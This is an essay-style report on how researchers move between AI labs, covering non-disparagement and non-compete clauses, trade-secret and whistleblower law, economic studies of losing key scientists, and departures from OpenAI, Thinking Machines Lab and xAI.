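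Google DeepMind faced the same complaint in November 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, had left the previous month over Google's military work and told the BBC that she would ignore a clause banning her from criticising Google for life. Her British colleagues then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which draws on a *Washington Post* investigation. Google said it did not apply the ban to former employees and had removed it from new contracts. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reports that it left existing contracts unchanged. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes one staff member, who told the *Post* that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Staff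 want the clause removed in writing, which is reasonable because Google could later decide to enforce it.

DeepMind included its clause in the terms of the job, whereas OpenAI presented its clause when employees left and threatened pay they had already earned. A new recruit can refuse the job before having any earned pay to lose, although few people negotiate over what they may say years later.

### What a leaver may take

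Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It applies in California too, and it restricts what information people can use or disclose rather than where they can work.

| What a leaver carries | Whether the old lab can stop a rival using it |
|---|---|
| Model weights, code and internal documents | Usually, and copying them can be a crime |
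| A specific secret held in memory, such as an unpublished training recipe | In law, yes, but misuse is hard to prove |
| Knowledge of which experiments failed | Sometimes, with even greater problems of proof |
| General skill and judgment | No |

Copying files leaves evidence. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, alleged that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before he left in 2016. Uber, which had bought his start-up, settled with Waymo for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison, but President Trump later pardoned him.

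It is much harder to stop people from using secrets they remember. Some American courts accept the "inevitable disclosure" argument, that a person in a very similar new job cannot help using the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject it because it would amount to a non-compete that the employee never signed. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act also forbids judges to block someone from taking a job. They may attach conditions to the job only if there is evidence of threatened misuse, and the person's knowledge alone is not enough.

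Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that its departing employees had taken source code and other secrets. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026. She wrote that the complaint identified no misconduct by OpenAI and pointed only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026).

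xAI returned with a narrower claim about one engineer, Xuechen Li, and a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and did not let xAI amend it again. She found that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI encouraged Li to reveal secrets or knew he might have done so, as Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI says Li never worked there. xAI is suing him separately, and he denies wrongdoing, so Lin's ruling does not settle whether he took anything.

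Even with a better-supported case, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the stolen secrets, a problem described in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Investigators can search a rival's computers for copied code, but an idea about how to mix training data may leave no recognisable trace in a finished model. A lab can therefore protect its files much better than the tacit knowledge that makes its researchers valuable.

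### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Even a valid confidentiality agreement cannot legally prevent every disclosure. American securities rules forbid companies from impeding reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the commission that the company's agreements impeded such reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make them. California law more generally protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. Neither rule gives much protection to employees who disclose something dangerous but legal.

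California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. It forbids frontier developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from punishing those who do. It also covers reports that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response.

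SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who stumbles on a danger may not qualify. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to act. It does not protect reports to journalists, the public or outside evaluators such as METR, which was at the centre of one of OpenAI's disputed dismissals in October 2026. A researcher who wants to warn the public must still rely on other laws or on the lab choosing not to retaliate.

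British law covers more kinds of worker. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects disclosures about likely danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, so it might protect a warning about a specific unsafe system but not an ethical objection to military contracts. It also cancels any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Workers who tell the public must meet stricter conditions to be protected than those who tell an employer or regulator.

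### What non-competes do to mobility and innovation

In 1985 Michigan repealed a law banning non-competes, apparently by accident while reforming its competition rules. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, 2009) treats the repeal as a natural experiment, using patents to track inventors in Michigan and in states that still did not enforce the clauses. Relative to those states, inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 per cent, and by about twice that among specialists in narrow technical fields. Since legislators apparently did not intend the change, they were probably not responding to trends in inventors' careers. However, patent records miss people who move without patenting again, and the Michigan inventors worked in an economy dominated by the car industry.

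Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming (2015) later found that the change also led inventors, especially those whose work was most influential, to leave Michigan for states that did not enforce non-competes. British start-ups make a similar argument about losing people to California. Hawaii's 2015 ban on non-competes is closer to the case of AI because it applied only to technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) found that these workers' mobility then rose by 11 per cent and the pay of new hires by 4 per cent.

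Non-competes could in theory help or harm innovation. They give employers more reason to train staff and share secrets with them, but slow the spread of ideas. The Department for Business and Trade cites a study in which training was 14 per cent higher where enforceability was average than where there was none. It concludes that researchers have reached no consensus on innovation. More recent evidence points towards harm. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei (2023) studied changes in American state law and found that a typical increase in enforceability led to 16 to 19 per cent fewer citation-weighted patents over ten years.

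### Restraints in a field with safety risks

These studies treat more innovation as a benefit. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast could read them as an argument for non-competes, which might delay the spread of dangerous know-how to less careful labs. The wait before a leaver can join a competitor also gives the old lab time to change passwords and fix weaknesses the leaver knows about. But a non-compete may also keep a skilled researcher inside a reckless lab. It slows the competitor while helping the current employer, and nobody has measured the net effect on the pace or safety of AI.

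Non-competes also weaken staff threats to leave. In the earlier illustrative example, a job offer worth $2.4 million made leaving the better choice once 40 per cent of staff were expected to go. If an unpaid year out of work cut the offer's value by a quarter, to $1.8 million, that threshold would rise to 55 per cent. Non-competes would have strengthened the position of OpenAI's directors in 2023, but they would also strengthen executives whose researchers objected to a reckless project.

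Most non-competes apply regardless of why a person leaves. A safety researcher may have to wait as long to start a new job as someone hired to build a competing model. Short, paid restrictions for people with the most sensitive knowledge, with exemptions for moves to government or independent evaluators, would keep some of the security benefit while restricting fewer people for less time. Few labs in California could impose even these restrictions without a change in state law.

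The safety case for non-disparagement clauses is much weaker. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law already cover model weights and security flaws, so a ban on criticism mainly protects the lab's reputation. Such a ban can be fair when both sides want to end a dispute and the employee gets new money for agreeing. OpenAI offered departing staff only the equity they had already earned in return.

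## What studies of scientists and inventors show about losing a key person

Labs offer some researchers tens of millions of dollars to stay, which makes sense only if losing them would do great damage. Comparing a lab's work before and after a resignation is a poor way to measure that damage, because people often leave when a project is already failing or because managers have cut its resources. The work might have got worse even if they had stayed.

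Economists have therefore looked for losses whose timing had little to do with how the work was going, such as sudden deaths, the Nazi purge of German universities and the emigration of Soviet mathematicians. Most of their studies measure the effect on the people left behind and exclude the organisation's loss of the missing person's own work, so finding no effect does not mean the person was unimportant.

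### Losing a source of ideas

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They traced 5,267 coauthors of these scientists and matched nearly all of them with similar researchers whose own eminent coauthor was still alive. Until the death, the two groups had similar output and were at similar career stages.

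Azoulay and colleagues weighted each paper by how often researchers cite its journal. On this measure, the coauthors' yearly output fell by about 8 per cent after the death, or about 5 per cent excluding papers the dead scientist had co-written. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output never recovered. As a check, they gave the comparison group invented dates of death and found no effect.

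After a scientist died, the total output of close or recent coauthors fell slightly more than that of other coauthors, but the difference could easily have been chance. If the harm came mainly from losing a working partner, close or recent coauthors should have lost the most. On average, more than nine years had passed since a coauthor's last joint paper with the scientist. Coauthors also did not lose more when the scientist had influence over government research grants. Those who worked on the topics most similar to the scientist's lost more, over 12 per cent of their output, whether or not they worked at the same institution.

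The economists concluded that the coauthors had mostly lost a source of ideas. They called their case circumstantial, and they could not rule out that some of the dead scientists had helped coauthors by influencing journal editors.

Emigration is a closer parallel to resignation than death is, because most people who resign keep working somewhere else. In *Which Peers Matter?*, Borjas and Doran measured the output of Soviet mathematicians who stayed when their colleagues emigrated. Of 12,224 active Soviet mathematicians, 1,051 moved abroad after the Soviet Union collapsed and continued to publish there.

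Mathematicians who lost many peers may have differed in other ways from those who lost few. Borjas and Doran therefore compared mathematicians by how many of their coauthors, department colleagues and fellow specialists were Jewish, because antisemitism gave Jewish mathematicians a stronger reason to leave. That number predicted how many of their peers would emigrate, but nobody had chosen their peers in anticipation of the Soviet collapse.

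Losing coauthors to emigration made no consistent difference to the average mathematician. But the 5 per cent with the best coauthors published 8 per cent less for every 10 per cent of their coauthors who emigrated. This suggests that losing an exceptional collaborator can do harm even if that person is alive and still publishing.

### Losing a working partnership

Most patent inventors work for companies, so their situation is closer to that of AI researchers. In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used American tax and patent records from 1996 to 2012 to study people who had shared a patent with an inventor who died early. They identified 4,714 such deaths and compared the survivors' later careers with those of similar inventors who had not lost a partner. After eight years, the survivors earned 4 per cent less than they otherwise would have, and their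 citation-weighted patents were down 15 per cent.

The effect came from close-knit teams. Jaravel and colleagues attribute the loss mostly to experience of working together, which makes a partnership more valuable over time. A replacement with the same skills would still have to build up that experience. The researchers ruled out disruption to the whole firm, the loss of useful contacts and the loss of a more accomplished partner's knowledge as the main explanations.

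Partnerships can also end when an employer fails. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their company went bankrupt. Inventors who had worked together were likely to move to the same new firm, and those who did became more productive. This evidence is weaker than that from sudden deaths, because a bankrupt company may have been doing badly for years. It is still consistent with Jaravel and colleagues' conclusion that an inventor's productivity depends partly on the team.

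*Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), by Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, examined whether people do worse after leaving their team. It studied stock analysts at American investment banks whom clients had ranked among the best in their industry. Those who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. It was steepest for analysts who moved alone or joined a bank with weaker research support. Analysts who took teammates with them, or who moved to a stronger bank, showed no significant decline.

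These analysts chose when to move, and an analyst is most likely to get a good offer after an unusually good year, so some of the decline may have been a return to normal. A return to normal cannot easily explain why analysts who moved with teammates did better than those who moved alone. The study suggests that when a star leaves without the team, the new employer gains less than the old one loses.

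### Colleagues and students

In April 1933 Germany's new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, and most professors were civil servants. By the end of 1934 universities had lost 18 per cent of their mathematicians and about 13 per cent of their physicists and chemists. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while many other departments lost nobody. Because the losses were so uneven, researchers can compare scientists who lost colleagues with scientists who did not.

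Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, followed 690 people who received doctorates in mathematics from German universities between 1923 and 1938. Good students tend to choose good departments, which makes it hard to tell how much the department itself helps them. The Nazi government's dismissal of professors changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to the students. Waldinger measured that quality by how often other researchers cited the professors' work.

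A fall of one standard deviation in a department's quality, a common measure of how much departments differ, cut a student's chance of ever becoming a full professor by about 10 percentage points, from an average of 19 per cent. The chance of publishing a dissertation in a leading journal fell by 13 points, from an average of 24 per cent. Students whose own supervisors had been highly cited suffered most, according to Times Higher Education.

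The professors who kept their posts did much better. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found no sign that losing department colleagues, even outstanding ones, made physicists, chemists or mathematicians less productive. An earlier draft, also called *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009), reports much the same result for mathematicians and theoretical physicists. These scientists rarely needed a laboratory, so taking over the dismissed scientists' laboratories probably doesn't explain the finding.

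Professors who lost a coauthor did become less productive. In the 2009 draft, losing a coauthor of average quality reduced a physicist's output by about 13 per cent and a chemist's by 16.5 per cent. Output fell only if the two had published a paper together in the previous four years. Many of these coauthors worked at different universities, so a dismissal in another city could badly affect a professor even when dismissals in the same department did not.

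In a summary of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger argues that young researchers depend on their department because they do not yet have a professional network outside it. The findings on American deaths in *Superstar Extinction* fit this explanation, since the deaths did less damage to older coauthors and almost none to those more than 25 years past their final degree.

The purge still did German science serious harm. The dismissed mathematicians made up 18 per cent of the profession but accounted for 47 per cent of its citations. In 1934 the Nazi education minister asked the mathematician David Hilbert how mathematics at Göttingen was doing. "There is really none any more," he replied. The remaining professors were working about as well as before, but the university had lost most of its best people.

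Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found a similar effect on students in AI, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024). Many AI professors left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and students at those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. Gofman and Jin think the most likely reason is that the students learned less about AI. Because the professors chose to leave, other changes at those universities could account for part of the effect, although Gofman and Jin's checks suggest that such changes are unlikely to explain it.

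### Making room for other people

The emigration of Soviet mathematicians hurt some of those who stayed but helped others. When the share of a field's specialists who emigrated rose by 10 percentage points, those who stayed published about 7 per cent more papers a year. Borjas and Doran attribute this to less competition for a limited number of university posts and other resources.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, looked for a similar effect after the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists, some sudden and some after long illnesses. They used software that groups papers by content to identify 3,076 narrow fields in which these scientists had recently worked, then compared them with 31,142 similar fields whose leading scientists had not died.

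After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the field, and everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. Within five years, newcomers to the field had made up for the whole decline. The number of newcomers' papers in the top 1 per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number of their little-cited papers barely changed.

Most newcomers had done little or no work in the field before, and they addressed its central questions by drawing on different earlier research. The fall of 20.7 per cent among collaborators is not directly comparable with the 5 to 8 per cent in *Superstar Extinction*, because it counts only papers in one narrow field. A collaborator who moved to a new topic and stayed just as productive would still add to the fall.

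Few of the 452 scientists who died had formal power to keep newcomers out. In the five years before their deaths, three sat on the panels that review applications for government medical research grants, and three others edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous expert. Newcomers published about 13 per cent more after the death of a scientist with above-average citations, compared with about 4 per cent more after the death of a less cited one.

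Collaborators may continue to discourage outsiders after a scientist dies. Fewer newcomers entered fields whose researchers mostly worked with one another, or in which the dead scientist's collaborators helped to award grants. Azoulay and colleagues present these patterns as correlations, and several of the differences are too small to be sure of.

### From universities to AI labs

These studies reach different results largely because they measure people with different ties to the person who was lost. The same distinctions apply inside an AI lab.

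| Tie to the person lost | Usual effect on those who remained | Closest counterpart at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Coauthor on similar problems | Lasting loss that takes years to appear | Researchers who build on the leaver's ideas |
| Member of a close-knit team | Lasting loss of output and pay | The leaver's own team |
| Doctoral student | Large loss, felt over a whole career | Junior staff whom the leaver was training |
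| Professor in the same department | No detectable change | Staff on unrelated projects |
| Outsider or competitor for resources | Gain | Staff whose proposals the leaver had opposed |

The German professors who carried on as before offer little reassurance to an AI lab, because its researchers are more like coauthors than department colleagues. Colleagues in a university department often work on separate problems, whereas training a large model requires many people to work on the same one. Only about 12 per cent of the coauthors in *Superstar Extinction* worked at the same institution as the scientist who died, so the damage was spread across many universities. At a secretive AI lab, most of a researcher's close collaborators work for the same company, which would bear most of the damage if the researcher left.

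Even so, the loss may be small compared with the whole lab. Suppose a researcher works closely with 40 colleagues, and each becomes 15 per cent less productive after the researcher leaves. Besides the researcher, the lab then loses the equivalent of six people, which is a lot for one resignation but only 0.3 per cent of a staff of 2,000. The loss would matter far more if those 40 people were designing the next model.

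How soon the damage would appear is harder to predict. The inventors' 15 per cent loss was measured eight years after the death, which is longer than Anthropic has existed. AI research moves faster, so the damage might appear sooner, but a lab can also replace people more quickly than the German universities could. They often left posts empty for years, partly because replacing many of the dismissed professors meant paying both a pension and a salary.

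Studies of deaths probably understate the harm to a lab's competitive position, because a dead scientist cannot join a rival. If a lab loses the equivalent of five researchers when someone resigns, and its competitor gains the equivalent of three, the gap between them changes by eight. A resignation is also much more likely than a sudden death to persuade colleagues to leave, but people who resign can often hand over their work first. Former colleagues of the Soviet mathematicians could read the work those mathematicians published abroad, but a lab can learn much less from a former employee whose new work is secret.

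### When compute is scarce

Both teams of economists who studied deaths of life scientists warned about applying their results to other fields. Azoulay and colleagues noted in 2008 that collaboration may work differently in fields that rely more on expensive equipment. In 2019, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin cautioned against extending their results to "big science", such as particle physics, in which a few large teams share very costly machines. Frontier AI research has a similar structure.

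Borjas and Doran's model shows why equipment matters. In its simplest form, the short-run change in each remaining researcher's productivity is

(*φ* − *s*) × *m*

Here *m* is the percentage change in the number of researchers (negative when people leave), *φ* is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 per cent, and *s* is the share of output that comes from equipment and other resources. Under the model's assumptions, fewer researchers means fewer ideas but more equipment for each person who stays.

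Suppose 10 per cent of researchers leave and *φ* is 0.4. In a field where equipment contributes little, with *s* at 0.2, each remaining researcher becomes 2 per cent less productive. In a lab where compute contributes a lot, with *s* at 0.6, each becomes 2 per cent more productive, because they gain more from the spare compute than they lose from the missing ideas. That lab as a whole still produces about 8 per cent less. These values are illustrative, since nobody has published reliable estimates of *φ* or *s* for a frontier lab.

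The short-run version fits labs that have committed to buying compute years ahead. If a lab could instead cut its compute in line with its staff, the remaining staff would not have extra compute per person, and the only effect would be the loss of ideas.

The model treats researchers as interchangeable, which is a serious weakness for studying the loss of key people. Expensive equipment may reduce the damage when most researchers leave, but it increases the damage when a lab loses one of the few people whose judgment decides how it uses its compute.

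The same few people can also hold back good ideas. Hardly any of the eminent life scientists controlled grants, but an AI lab's research leaders decide who gets compute, so their departure could help colleagues whose proposals they had turned down. However, the newcomers who revived fields after a death mostly came from outside those fields, and an outsider can't try a new approach on a lab's largest models without first getting a job there.

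None of these studies covers a workplace where AI models do part of the research. Losing a colleague in such a workplace may hurt the rest of the team less than it hurt the inventors in these studies.

### Measuring departures from AI labs

The best-known figures on AI researchers' careers, from SignalFire and Zeki, record how long people stay and where they go. They don't measure how much a departure hurts the old lab's research or helps the new lab's. Simply comparing the labs' research would not show this either, because researchers tend to leave labs that are already falling behind.

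A better test would use departures that had nothing to do with how the research was going. Britain's promised limits on non-competes could allow such a test if they suddenly made it easier for Google DeepMind's London staff to leave while conditions for its Californian staff stayed the same. Anthropic's share-sale dates might allow another, because some people will leave once they can sell their shares, whatever the state of their project. Outsiders would still struggle to measure the effect on research, because labs keep much of their most valuable work secret and each new model combines the work of hundreds of people.

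## When founders or whole teams leave together

Most of the people in these studies lost one colleague at a time. When a whole team leaves a lab, its members keep their working partnerships, so the old lab loses more and a new competitor can start sooner. But a joint exit is harder to arrange than a single resignation, because the members have to agree in private, and they need money and chips if they want to start their own lab.

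### The exit that founded Anthropic

At the end of 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, read a prepared statement on a staff video call, saying that he, his sister Daniela and several colleagues were leaving to start a company. Sam Altman then asked everyone who had resigned to leave the call. This account comes from a book by the journalist Karen Hao, based on interviews with about 260 people and summarised in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). According to a *Wall Street Journal* history republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, nearly a dozen people left besides the two Amodeis. The founders of their company, Anthropic, included Tom Brown, lead author of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, so they knew how to train a large model.

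Amodei usually explains the split as a matter of vision and trust. According to NDTV, he said on a podcast that he and a few colleagues had formed their own idea of how to make AI and what the company should stand for. Business Today (2026) reports that in June 2026 he asked why anyone would argue when "you don't have the same vision and you don't trust them". In Hao's more specific account, Amodei wanted OpenAI to gain a technical lead and use the time to reduce risks before releasing models. Hao also reports that some of his team found that Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had led them to expect, and feared that OpenAI could not stop Microsoft from using an unsafe model.

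The *Journal* history also describes quarrels over power and credit. In 2018 Altman promised Amodei that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had told both men they could dismiss him if he did a bad job. Mira Murati and Sutskever made a similar complaint about Altman years later. Amodei and his sister also kept Brockman off the language-model project, although Altman lobbied for him.

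OpenAI's leaders had grievances too. In 2020, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which they denied. Brockman wrote in a peer review that Daniela Amodei abused her power to create bureaucracy and get her way, and Altman called the review "tough but fair". In Hao's account, some staff resented Dario Amodei's team for taking much of the compute and keeping documents that even other executives couldn't open. Safety and power can't be neatly separated as causes of the split, because whoever ran the research would also have had a large say in when OpenAI released its models.

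Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Amodei replied that he would have to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. By then he had sounded out a friend from graduate school and a few close colleagues. They expected training to become so expensive that the chance to start an independent lab might not last. Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations, working with their lawyers.

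They announced Anthropic in May 2021 with $124 million from investors, and raised another $580 million the following year. They were right about the cost. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, also founded by a group leaving a large lab, raised almost ten times as much as Anthropic's first round in a seed round led by Radical Ventures.

OpenAI lost about a third of the team that had scaled up GPT-3. When it began work on GPT-4, most of the developers of its training software had gone to Anthropic, and Brockman built a new platform. This is an unusually clear example of a lab owning its code but losing the people who understood it. OpenAI still had Microsoft's money and computers, and Sutskever was still chief scientist. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, nearly three years after GPT-3, but nobody has shown how much of that gap the departures caused.

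The exit also affected OpenAI's product plans. In autumn 2022 its managers heard a rumour that Anthropic was testing a chatbot and might release it soon. Hao writes that they stopped waiting for GPT-4 and created ChatGPT in about two weeks by putting an existing model behind a chat interface. Anthropic had no plans for an early release.

Both organisations have done extremely well since. Anthropic's offer price in November 2026 valued it at well over $1 trillion. OpenAI replaced the departed team within a few years, but has had to compete with it ever since.

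### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati left OpenAI in September 2024 and started Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues. In July 2025 the lab raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, left for Meta that October. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired back two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that at least two other researchers left the same week.

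The two companies explain Zoph's exit differently. Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed him for "unethical conduct". A source close to the lab told WIRED that he had shared confidential information with competitors, but Siegler notes that WIRED could not verify this. Fidji Simo, the OpenAI executive who hired him, wrote in a memo that Zoph had told Murati on the Monday that he was thinking of leaving and that she fired him on the Wednesday. Simo also wrote that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

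Simo also wrote on X that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). If so, Zoph, then the lab's chief technology officer, was probably talking to a competitor for some time before he told his chief executive. That would explain Murati's anger, but it wouldn't show that he gave the competitor secrets, and the public evidence doesn't settle whether he did.

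Money seems to have mattered more than any quarrel. An anonymous former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told Kahn and Goldman that some were getting "insane packages" to return. The researcher guessed that Simo saw a chance to hurt the lab's fundraising, since investors dislike seeing founders leave. Kahn and Goldman also note that new labs struggle to get enough chips and that Thinking Machines had released only one product, Tinker, a tool for customising other developers' models. The lack of a clear product plan had frustrated staff. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product, had already lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta.

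Murati appointed Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software PyTorch, to replace Zoph. In July 2026 the lab released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a model that has 975 billion parameters and uses 41 billion at a time. The lab could therefore still train large models, although some of the people who left in January may have contributed to the early work.

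Two weeks later another co-founder, Lilian Weng, resigned, writing that stress and workload had gone "beyond what my health can sustain physically". The next day, OpenAI confirmed that she was rejoining it (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). Her explanation may be true, since a research job at a large company can be less punishing than running a start-up. Her departure meant that at least four co-founders had left in ten months. John Schulman, who had also co-founded OpenAI, was still chief scientist that summer.

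Investors are still interested in the lab. In September it was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chip maker Nvidia, at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). That valuation is more than three times the 2025 figure but below the $50 billion under discussion before the January departures. On 6 November the lab was still preparing the round, and a third of its team had left, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко).

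OpenAI did not keep Metz and Zoph for long either, as each stayed about seven months. Metz moved to Meta in August 2026 (Ina Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). The same week, Google announced that Zoph would join its Gemini team as a vice-president of research (杨, 2026, *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力 Gemini 研发*).

### The eleven who left xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 other people, all of whom had left by the end of March 2026. Some reports count 12 founders because they include Musk. The 2026 dates come from headlines on DoNews' *xAI* page.

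| Reported | Who left | Total gone, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Kyle Kosic, Christian Szegedy, Igor Babuschkin | 3 |
| 21 January 2026 | Greg Yang, citing Lyme disease | 4 |
| 11 February | Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, within 48 hours | 6 |
| 27 February | Toby Pohlen | 7 |
| By 26 March | Zihang Dai, Guodong Zhang and Manuel Kroiss | 10 |
| 30 March | Ross Nordeen | 11 |

Eight people left in under ten weeks, but they do not seem to have left as a team. They announced their exits separately and did not all join the same new company. Several events at xAI in those weeks could have prompted people to leave. SpaceX bought the lab at the start of February, which gave holders of xAI shares a stake in a company preparing to list. Musk reorganised the lab the day after the reports about Wu and Ba, so some of the later leavers may have lost their roles before they left.

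Musk split the staff into four teams, working on the Grok chatbot, coding, image generation and a project to simulate whole companies with AI. He later took direct charge, brought in people from Tesla and SpaceX, and began rebuilding the lab's technology and hiring faster. In May he dissolved xAI as a separate company and renamed it SpaceXAI. SpaceX also agreed to share the computing capacity of more than 220,000 chips with Anthropic, a competitor, which suggests that its own AI lab was not short of chips.

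In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), citing five anonymous insiders, reports that Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that they were his way to catch up. The purchase gave him a working team and a popular product at once, at a price few labs could pay. In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the team behind its image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

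### How a licence-and-hire deal works

A large company that wants a start-up's team can pay for its cooperation. In a licence-and-hire deal, the large company licenses the start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. The usual steps are:

1. The large company pays the start-up for a non-exclusive licence to its technology, so that the start-up can go on using and licensing it.
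2. The start-up passes much of the fee to its investors and other shareholders, who get roughly what a sale might have brought them.
3. The founders and chosen researchers resign and sign contracts with the large company, often with new equity or bonuses.
4. The start-up carries on under a new chief executive with its remaining staff, brand and customers.

The companies have mostly kept their terms private, so the figures below come from press reports at the time.

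| | Inflection | Character.AI | Windsurf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date and hiring company | March 2024, Microsoft | August 2024, Google | July 2025, Google |
| Payment | About $650m | About $2.7bn | About $2.4bn |
| Who moved | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and most of 70 staff | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and about 30 of 130 staff | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and about 40 staff |
| What remained | A small company that turned to business customers | A popular chatbot app that stopped training its own large models | A coding product and about 250 staff |

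American law requires companies to notify the competition authorities before they buy shares or assets above a certain value, and then to wait, usually for 30 days. Hiring people doesn't count as buying an asset, and taking a non-exclusive licence usually doesn't either, so a licence-and-hire deal can close in a day. The authorities can still investigate afterwards, but by then the team has moved and there is little they can undo.

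In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence, amounted to a merger it could review, because a team and its know-how can make up a business. It then cleared the deal without requiring either company to change anything, because it found that Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter much. Deals structured this way can therefore still be reviewed in Britain.

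In California, a large company can hire a start-up's staff without paying the start-up, because they can quit and join a competitor the next day. OpenAI is not publicly known to have paid Thinking Machines for the people it hired in January 2026. But paying gets the large company the legal right to use the start-up's code, and it can also get a promise from the start-up not to sue. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection $30 million specifically to waive claims over the hiring. Founders also usually own much of the start-up and sit on its board, which gives them financial and legal reasons not to ruin it by simply leaving. And because the large company makes its offers to the whole team at once, nobody has to guess whether colleagues will come too, as with Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023.

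The people left behind have the most to lose. Windsurf had been about to sell to OpenAI for a reported $3 billion, and its whole staff expected to share in the proceeds. When that deal lapsed, Google hired Windsurf's leaders. TechCrunch later reported that about half of Google's money went to investors and half to pay for the people it hired. Many other employees expected nothing until three days after the Google hires, when Cognition, another AI coding company, bought what remained of Windsurf and promised all of them a share. Within a month, Cognition had laid off 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave.

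These deals weaken the bargain that brings people to start-ups. An engineer accepts lower pay in exchange for shares that will be worth a lot if the company does well. In a licence-and-hire deal, the founders and investors can do well while the engineer's unvested shares become worth very little. Staff who fear this have a reason to leave early, or to insist on terms that pay them if the founders go.

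### What Google paid for Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer joined Google in 2000 and worked early on its search engine's spelling correction (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). He later co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in nearly all of today's large language models. He left in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot he had built with De Freitas, and the two founded Character.AI.

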